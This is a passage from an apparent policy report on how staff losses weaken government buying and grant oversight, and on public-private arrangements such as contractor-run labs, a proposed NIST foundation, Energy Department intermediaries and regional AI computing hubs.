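Good buyers attracted and admitted more bidders. In Russia's auctions, an official sets a maximum price, and if only one supplier qualifies, that supplier gets the maximum. This happened in 22% of cases. An official who writes an odd specification or demands a large deposit can therefore leave only one qualified supplier, who then gets the maximum price even if the official took no bribe.

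Best and colleagues studied off-the-shelf goods, such as medicines, in a country where officials vary widely in ability. Their exact percentage may not apply to AI contracts, whose quality is much harder to compare. The percentage also depends on the statistical method. Decarolis and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study that put it at 60%.

Bribery seems to explain only a small share of this waste. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) examines Italian public bodies' purchases of standard goods before and after a new central agency, Consip, began offering negotiated deals. Officials who overpaid in return for bribes would have a reason to avoid Consip, while those who overpaid through ignorance or red tape would be glad to use it. Based on who switched, the paper estimates that 83% of the waste was passive, meaning that the official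 gained nothing from it. Adding anti-corruption forms would do little about passive waste and could make it worse by taking up officials' time.

The estimate relies on guessing officials' motives from their choices, and its data cover 21 kinds of ordinary goods, such as paper and laptops. It also is not a simple argument for central control, because an earlier version of the study by Bandiera and colleagues found that the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies.

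A capable central office can still help weak buyers, including those that never use its contracts. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, found that after Consip entered a market, prices fell by 22% for public bodies that kept buying for themselves. The least competent buyers gained most, especially on complicated goods such as laptops, apparently because they learned from Consip's published prices what to expect.

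### The weaker links

There is less evidence that monitoring turns into paperwork when staff are overstretched, and most of it comes from official inquiries into single failures. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported in 2021 that officials rotated out so often that agencies kept losing what they had learned. Monitoring tended to record whether contractors had finished their tasks, so a project could succeed on paper by "doing the wrong thing perfectly". A war zone is an extreme setting, though, and poor security kept officials away from projects even when agencies had enough staff.

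HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013, shows several of the steps together. The agency in charge ordered the site before it knew important technical requirements, and agreed to reimburse the contractors' costs. According to government auditors, the bill for the main system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in under three years. Staff who lacked the authority to order extra work from contractors did so about 40 times, at a cost of some $30 million. Lack of skill was only one cause of the failure, as a fixed political deadline also contributed.

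The last step, where a programme survives only in name, is the hardest to document because the usual evidence is the programme's own reports. An agency can still publish those after losing the staff and skill to run the programme.

### The National Science Foundation

NSF has had to do more AI work with fewer people. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, including 30 IT managers. That August, NSF and Nvidia promised $152 million for open AI models for scientists, and NSF has also been making its pilot programme for AI computing time permanent.

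Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) reports that NSF lost 18.3% of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025. NSF's chief management officer said in February 2026 that about 1,300 people remained, "which is too low". A loss of 500 people that left 1,300 would be a fall of about 28%, not 18.3%, so the two figures probably cover different periods or different kinds of departure.

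Awards have slowed at NSF. With nine days left in the financial year, the agency had made far fewer grants than usual and was more than $1 billion behind, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). These figures measure how much money NSF had given out, which is only a rough guide to how long each applicant waited.

A shortage of staff is an obvious possible cause of the slowdown in NSF grants, but not the only one. In May, Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that NSF seemed to be limiting grants to certain universities for unclear reasons. A general lack of staff would not explain why those universities in particular were affected.

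The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has had similar troubles, and their causes are better documented. From October 2025 to late March 2026 it approved about 1,900 new grants, fewer than half the usual number, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). A government shutdown had delayed review meetings, and new software that searched proposals for words such as "racism" had held up some proposals. One institute also warned that it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few people to process grants. The health department replied that the pace had returned to normal and that NIH would spend all its money.

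NSF's managers see some benefits in the changes. Three layers of managers now separate most employees from the agency's head, down from five. NSF also plans to cut its calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, which should save staff and applicants time. In the example of the ten officials, this would reduce the 10,000 hours spent choosing new awards. However, staff will have to send proposals from each broader call to the right experts, and narrow calls, such as NSF's earlier one on AI safety, may disappear.

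It is less clear what has happened to NSF's oversight of existing grants. Its AI institutes, large university research centres, often have long agreements with outside partners, and FedScoop reports that staff turnover can strain these agreements. NSF has moved the officials who run the institutes closer to those who run its computing programmes, which may help them cooperate. But after NSF lost its headquarters in 2025, its staff worked from home and in several other buildings. In October, Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* that top NSF officials planned to leave by the end of the year.

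### 18F and the government AI institutes

After HealthCare.gov failed, the US government set up teams of technologists to help agencies build and buy software. One team, 18F, was part of GSA, the government's central buyer. The team worked on other agencies' projects and wrote a guide to buying custom software in small stages, so that an agency could drop a bad supplier early.

GSA closed 18F overnight on 1 March 2025 and dismissed its roughly 90 staff, calling the unit non-critical. 18F was supposed to cover its costs by charging other agencies fees, but an inspector general found in 2016 that it had lost more than $31 million in its first two and a half years. That loss was still much smaller than the overrun on HealthCare.gov, and the savings from preventing one such failure could have covered it.

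When GSA's nearly free AI deals began five months later, agencies had lost a team that could have helped them judge which products were worth building on. GSA kept some technologists, who built a site where officials can try several companies' models. In December 2025, the administration announced Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. These terms bring in people with recent skills, but they may leave before a large contract comes up for renewal.

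Governments also need specialists who can test AI models. UK AISI has advertised a budget of £66 million a year and salaries of up to about £145,000, high for the civil service but far below what a leading AI company pays. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had at most $10 million from Congress for 2024, and its first director left in February 2025. Current head counts for the two institutes are hard to find, so outsiders have to judge their strength from budgets and departures.

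### Resolution

UK AISI has lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who is leading Resolution, a new nonprofit that will use mathematical theory, experiments and AI tools to study how to make very capable AI systems safe. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, California, and expects to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It began in June 2026 and announced its first grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

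Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, promised it $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The $160 million is about four times the roughly £30 million in the Alignment Project, which the institute's alignment team ran.

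The founders say they did not join an AI company because they want to pursue ideas that companies neglect. They also think that if they find the safety problem is very hard, they can say so more loudly from outside. This is an argument for independence from companies, not from government.

The Alignment Project's 60 grants still need people who can judge whether a proof or an experiment delivers what the researchers promised, and UK AISI has lost some of the people best able to do that. Their departures may have had nothing to do with the institute's notice that it was unlikely to repeat the project in 2026.

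### Do outside experts fill the gap or widen it?

Supporters of private intermediaries would say that Resolution keeps scarce experts working for the public. It pays more than most nonprofits and universities, can hire quickly, and plans to publish its work openly by default. Part of its grant is for funding researchers elsewhere. If the founders would otherwise have gone to AI companies, the public is better off with them at a nonprofit, even though the government has lost them.

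The opposing view is that such organisations draw away the people a government needs to recover. Resolution accepts part of this. It says AI safety already has too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations, that its own recruiting from the same group may worsen the shortage, and that it doesn't currently plan to train beginners who need a lot of guidance. Its donor, Coefficient Giving, is adding to the competition by encouraging grantees, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, to consider higher salaries to attract top talent. A government institute with fixed pay scales can't easily match those salaries.

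Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make a broader version of this argument in *The Big Con* (2023), a book about the consulting industry. They argue that organisations learn by doing, so a government that pays consultants to do its thinking loses the chance to learn. Next time it knows less, needs the consultants more and is worse at judging their advice. Theodore Agnew, a British minister, had similarly complained in 2020 that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service.

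The book relies mainly on case studies, which don't establish whether governments weakened before or after they hired consultants. A government may hire consultants because pay limits and job cuts have already weakened it, in which case banning them would leave the work undone. Studies of English hospitals give the critics some statistical support. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues found that hospital trusts that spent more on management consultants became very slightly less efficient, and in later work they found that using consultants led to more demand for them. Struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, which could explain part of the efficiency result, though the researchers tried to allow for that.

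Unlike a consultancy, Resolution isn't paid by the British government, so it has no fee to gain from keeping officials dependent. But officials also have no contract under which they could ask it to check a model or train their staff, whereas a consultant has to answer the client's question.

Outside help can build an agency's own skill when its staff are able to learn from it. Lotti and colleagues found that Italian public bodies that had once bought through Consip, a state-owned company, later saved more when they bought for themselves. Consip published what it paid, and its customers still had officials who could use the information. To learn from Resolution in a similar way, UK AISI would need someone on its staff who can follow the research and apply it.

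Whether Resolution weakens the state therefore depends on where its researchers would otherwise have worked and whether the government replaces them, neither of which is known yet. If UK AISI hires a strong new chief scientist and keeps testing models well, Britain will have two centres of expertise instead of one. But if the post stays empty or the next recruits soon leave for better pay, the critics will have been right that Resolution weakened the state, even if its research is excellent.

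### USAID's contractors and charities

A government that hands a programme to an intermediary because it can't run the programme itself still needs people who can supervise the intermediary. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had long relied on contractors and charities to deliver most of its aid, while its own staff designed the programmes, signed the agreements and checked the results.

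USAID was short of supervisors even before 2025. Samantha Power, its head under President Biden, told Congress that each of its contracting officers managed more than $65 million a year, over four times the load at the Defense Department. Under USAID's largest contract, worth up to $9.5 billion, the company Chemonics ran a supply chain for medicines and other health goods. In early 2017, only 7% of its deliveries arrived on time and in full. Patients had to wait, but performance later recovered, so the agency and its contractor could still correct a serious failure.

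In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and within weeks it had put most of USAID's staff on leave or dismissed them. On 10 February the agency's inspector general, Paul Martin, reported that the cuts had largely disabled USAID's controls over $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. The staff who checked whether recipients had links to terrorist groups could not work. The freeze had also stopped the contracts of many outside firms that USAID paid to visit projects in dangerous places, so outsourced monitoring failed at the same time as the agency's own. The White House dismissed Martin the day after his report.

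Intermediaries also suffered when the agency stopped working. Chemonics sent hundreds of employees home without pay and said in a lawsuit that USAID owed it more than $100 million for work done in 2024. The charity Catholic Relief Services, which got about half its budget from USAID, prepared for deep cuts. A federal judge ordered the government to pay nearly $2 billion for work contractors and charities had already done, and on 5 March the Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to block the order. The order was of limited use to charities that had needed the cash for that month's salaries, and by then many smaller organisations had laid off their staff.

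In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling about 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes. The State Department took over the remaining 1,000 or so, with a few hundred of the more than 10,000 people who had worked for USAID. The administration chose to dismantle the agency, so the case can't show that gradual, ordinary staff losses lead to the same result. It does show how much USAID's private partners depended on officials to approve invoices, vet recipients and answer questions.

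## Which arrangements combine public authority with private administration?

A government can share the running of a programme with an outside organisation. In four American arrangements, a public body keeps some of the power while a university, nonprofit or consortium does much of the work.

### Research centres run by contractors

A federally funded research and development centre works mainly for the government, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it. The United States has about 40 of these centres, including 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. The main attraction is that the operator can ignore civil service pay scales and recruit specialists whom an agency would struggle to hire.

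The operator's board governs the centre, although the agency often has a say in who directs it. The agency decides what work to pay for, and the operator manages the research. Public auditors can examine the spending. Because the centre has access to government plans and companies' secrets, federal purchasing rules forbid it to compete with private firms for most other government work. Each agreement normally lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the agency must review whether it still needs the centre. The agreement must also cover what happens to the assets if the arrangement ends.

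### Foundations that support an agency

Congress has created nonprofits that raise private money for agencies such as NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and the Energy Department. NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has no such nonprofit. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, would give it a foundation that could pay for research on benchmarks and technical standards and support visiting researchers.

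The foundation would have 11 voting directors. The commerce secretary would appoint the first directors, if possible from a list drawn up with the National Academies, which advise the government on science. These directors would serve for about five years and the board would fill later vacancies itself, so the government's influence over the board would decline quickly. NIST's director would attend without a vote.

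The board would make the final decisions about the foundation's own grants. It would have to arrange yearly audits and open its records to the head of GAO, who would also evaluate the foundation within five years. The government would contribute only $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. If the foundation closed, bylaws written by the board would determine who got its assets.

The proposal has made little progress. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in June 2024, according to AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025. In June 2026 the committee approved ten bills on AI and data, but not this one, according to the committee's list. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

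### Partnership intermediaries and the Genesis Mission

Under the U.S. Code's *Use of partnership intermediaries* (2022), a federal laboratory can hire an intermediary to help it work with outside organisations such as small firms. The Energy Department began using intermediaries in 2023 and now has three, called EnergyWerx, ConnectWerx and TechWerx.

The law limits the role of partnership intermediary to state and local bodies and to nonprofits that a state or local government owns, charters, funds or operates, at least in part. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Intermediary Agreement (PIA) Guide* (2026) interprets this limit broadly, so a nonprofit can qualify because a state once funded it or provided its articles of incorporation. American nonprofit corporations generally file such articles with a state, so the limit may exclude very few of them.

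Suppose the department wants to pay small companies to test AI tools on the power grid. Officials write the call for applications, and the intermediary advertises it and checks who is eligible. Officials then choose the winners, a decision the guide calls "inherently governmental", and the intermediary signs a fixed-price contract with each one. When a company reaches a milestone, three sets of officials must approve its invoice before the department pays the intermediary, which then pays the company. The intermediary has its own board and earns a fee from the department, which reviews its performance every year and can terminate the agreement.

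The Department of Energy wants intermediaries mainly because they reach organisations that find federal grants daunting. Its *Partnership Intermediary Agreement* (2025) reports that the programme drew more than 2,000 applications in the 2024 financial year, and that nearly 60% of applicants said they had never worked with the department. Some of them might have applied for an ordinary grant anyway. Only 198 of the 409 organisations due to receive support had signed their agreements, so the process was not especially quick.

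TechWerx, operated by the nonprofit research institute RTI International, also administers the consortium for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI. The consortium organises working groups, promotes funding calls and helps members find partners (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). By July 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026), its members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as well as the national laboratories, and they had promised more than $800 million in support. That figure includes cash, computing credits, access to AI models and staff expertise, so it is as hard to interpret as the company gifts to NAIRR.

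RTI does not choose who gets the mission's research money. The Department of Energy's sample contract for these awards, *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), is directly between the department and the recipient. But RTI's matchmaking could still affect who wins, because a company that hears early which topics and partners officials favour has an advantage over an outsider, even if the officials judge every proposal fairly.

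### Regional computing consortia

In July 2026, NSF opened a $100 million competition for state and regional AI hubs. It plans to make about ten awards of $4–12 million over five years, with at most one per state or region (*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, 2026). NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, but each hub's members must find all the money for chips or cloud services. Cost may be one reason for this division. FedScoop reports that, according to an NSF official, the agency expects to be priced out of the most powerful systems.

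A university or nonprofit must lead each hub. The consortium writes its own charter, which sets out who governs it and how researchers get computing time. NSF's reviewers judge those rules when they choose the winners. NSF can then audit how a hub spends the federal grant, but the machines belong to the consortium's members or their suppliers.

Applicants have to document that their backers will pay for five years of computing, yet NSF forbids them to list these promises as formal cost sharing. NSF may therefore have little power to hold a university or company to its promise. NSF could stop its own funding, but the hub would then lose its support staff. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, so there are no hubs to study yet.

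New York's Empire AI is an older consortium of this kind. Its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state's two public university systems. It is a nonprofit whose board comes largely from its members, and the universities mostly choose which of their own researchers get computing time. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024 with a $400 million funding plan, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from the universities and donors such as the Simons Foundation. By the end of that year, its first machine was running at the University at Buffalo, a state university. A $10 million hub award would be 2.5% of Empire AI's original plan, so NSF could expect little influence over a consortium that size.

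In California, an AI safety act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 provides for a 14-member group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The state's government operations secretary appoints eight members, and legislative leaders appoint the other six, who include representatives of workers and consumers. This gives the public more say than Empire AI's structure does. But the group only has to deliver a plan by January 2027, after which it dissolves, and the provision takes effect only if legislators fund it.

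The four forms compare as follows:

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who makes final decisions | Who audits | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-run research centre | The operator | The agency, on which work to fund | The agency, its inspector general and GAO | The agency can hire another operator |
| Proposed NIST foundation | The commerce secretary, then the board itself | The board | An outside auditor, with records open to GAO | The bylaws settle who gets the assets |
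| Energy Department intermediary | The intermediary | The department | The department, its inspector general and GAO | The department can move new work to another intermediary |
| NSF hub | Whoever the hub's charter names | The hub, on computing time | NSF and its inspector general, for the NSF grant | NSF's money stops, and the members keep any machines they own |

### Safeguards on decisions

A law authorising the administrator prevents a later government from declaring the administrator illegal, as the Justice Department did with Natcast under the Government Corporation Control Act. The NIST bill would order the commerce secretary to create the foundation and would state that it is not a federal agency. But passing such a law is slow, and Congress has now been considering that foundation for more than two years.

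Two American AI programmes still lack this protection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would provide one, along with up to $100 million a year for three years. NAIRR also lacks this protection, although the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to approve a bill establishing it. Committee approval may not lead to much, as the history of the NIST foundation shows.

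When a public official makes the final decision, a private body can't hand out public resources on its own authority, and a rejected applicant has someone to appeal to. The phone subsidy fund in *Consumers' Research*, the Energy Department's intermediaries and the part of the Alignment Project that the UK government funds all work this way. But the official needs time to read the applications and can reject a good project for political reasons. An agency could limit that risk by letting officials reject a recommendation only in writing and on grounds set in advance.

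Publishing the reasons for awards makes it harder for an administrator to favour a friend or for an official to approve a list without reading it. The Energy Department requires officials to keep a defensible selection record, which is useful to an auditor but not to the public. NASA publishes its reasoning for many of its large contracts. In 2021 it explained why it had chosen SpaceX over two rivals to build a Moon lander, including the strengths and weaknesses of each bid. Both rivals protested, and NASA had to pause the work for months, but the rivals would have received an explanation even if NASA had not published one. For small research grants, writing a paragraph on each winner would take little time. Reasons for rejections are better sent privately, because publishing them could embarrass applicants or reveal their ideas.

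Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop insiders from steering money to themselves. Under the NIST bill, directors and staff could not take part in any discussion that would affect their own finances, a relative's, or those of a company they were negotiating a job with. The foundation would also have to name its donors every year and limit donors' power to choose recipients. But strict rules exclude some of the best-informed people in a small field, and some donors will not give if they have to be named.

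Such rules also need to cover the agency's own staff. In 2018 NIH stopped a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking is good for the heart. Alcohol companies had promised about two-thirds of the money through NIH's foundation. An NIH inquiry found that officials had privately courted the companies and seemed to have slanted the case for the trial towards finding a benefit. A rule that applied only to the foundation's directors would not have covered these officials.

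### Safeguards against failure

Naming a successor in advance keeps awards going when an administrator closes. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, hires backup operators for this purpose. In 2017, after the company behind the .wed domain failed to keep it running properly, ICANN transferred the domain to one of these backups, the British registry Nominet. This works only if the backup can get up-to-date records, and somebody has to pay it to stay ready. The Energy Department has a looser version, in which each of its three intermediaries can do every type of work, so one could take over from another. But the companies' contracts are with the intermediary, so the department would also need a way to transfer them.

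An operator may stay in business but do the job badly, so the government needs the right to take over operations or replace the operator without stopping the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and management problems, the Energy Department held a competition and hired a new company to run the laboratory, then replaced that company in 2018. The government owned the site, and most of the staff changed employers. But the university was a partner in both new companies, which suggests that few organisations could do the job.

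An operator that may lose a facility has less reason to invest in it, so the government has to pay for most improvements itself. To take over a facility, the government needs control of the software, records and user accounts as well as the building. NSF will not have that control over its hubs. If a hub failed, NSF could find another organisation to provide training, but it could not keep the machines running.

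Holding money in trust protects it from the administrator's creditors and from managers who want to spend it on something else. American nuclear plant owners must keep the money for dismantling their plants in funds outside their control, partly in case they go bankrupt. The NIST bill sets a weaker rule, requiring the foundation to keep federal money and donations in separate accounts. A trust is also harder to redirect when priorities change. Moving money out of the funder's hands doesn't always protect it, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees and the climate nonprofits with accounts at Citibank found.

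The Energy Department does nearly the opposite, paying its intermediaries for completed milestones. An intermediary that collapsed would therefore hold little public money. As in the Alignment Project, the recipients must finance the work until each payment arrives.

Finally, a minimum in-house team keeps the government from losing the ability to tell whether the administrator is doing its job. Congress has set a similar requirement for the military, which may spend no more than half of its money for major equipment repairs on contractors. The rule keeps skilled staff in government workshops, but it can force the military to do work that a contractor would do more cheaply.

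For a grant programme, the minimum could be set in hours of staff time. If checking an award properly takes 20 hours a year, 200 awards need 4,000 hours, or two and a half full-time officials at 1,600 hours each. If staff left, the agency would have to hire more people or make fewer awards. The officials' skill matters as much as their number. At the Energy Department, officials who give final approval to its intermediaries' invoices must have at least seven years' experience in grants or purchasing. A programme on AI safety would also need somebody who understands the research.

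### Do mixed bodies blur responsibility?

Critics of mixed arrangements object that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. A company that applies to the Energy Department through TechWerx uses TechWerx's website, waits for a decision by one government office and signs a contract with RTI. Several more offices can then delay its payment. If the payment is late, the company may not know whom to call, and each office can truthfully reply that another had to approve the payment.

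Defenders of these arrangements can reply that work can be shared without splitting responsibility for each decision. The Energy Department's guide assigns the choice of winners to one office and the final approval of payments to one official. This division would be clearer to outsiders if the department also named the office and the official with each award and gave applicants a single place to complain. Responsibility can also be unclear in fully public programmes, since a minister, an agency head and a review panel may all influence one grant.

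Garrido-Merchán gives a more ambitious version of this reply, based on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that irrigation systems, fisheries and forests could last for centuries under several overlapping authorities. The successful ones tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. A regional computing hub could adopt all three. But researchers, unlike farmers on a shared canal, can't see who is taking too much unless the hub publishes how many chip-hours each user received.

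The objection is strongest where no single body has the power to fix a problem. If an NSF hub's corporate partner withdrew its chips, the university in charge could not replace them, NSF would not pay for them, and the state might never have promised anything. Naming a responsible official would not help much, because the official would have neither the money nor the authority to restore the service.
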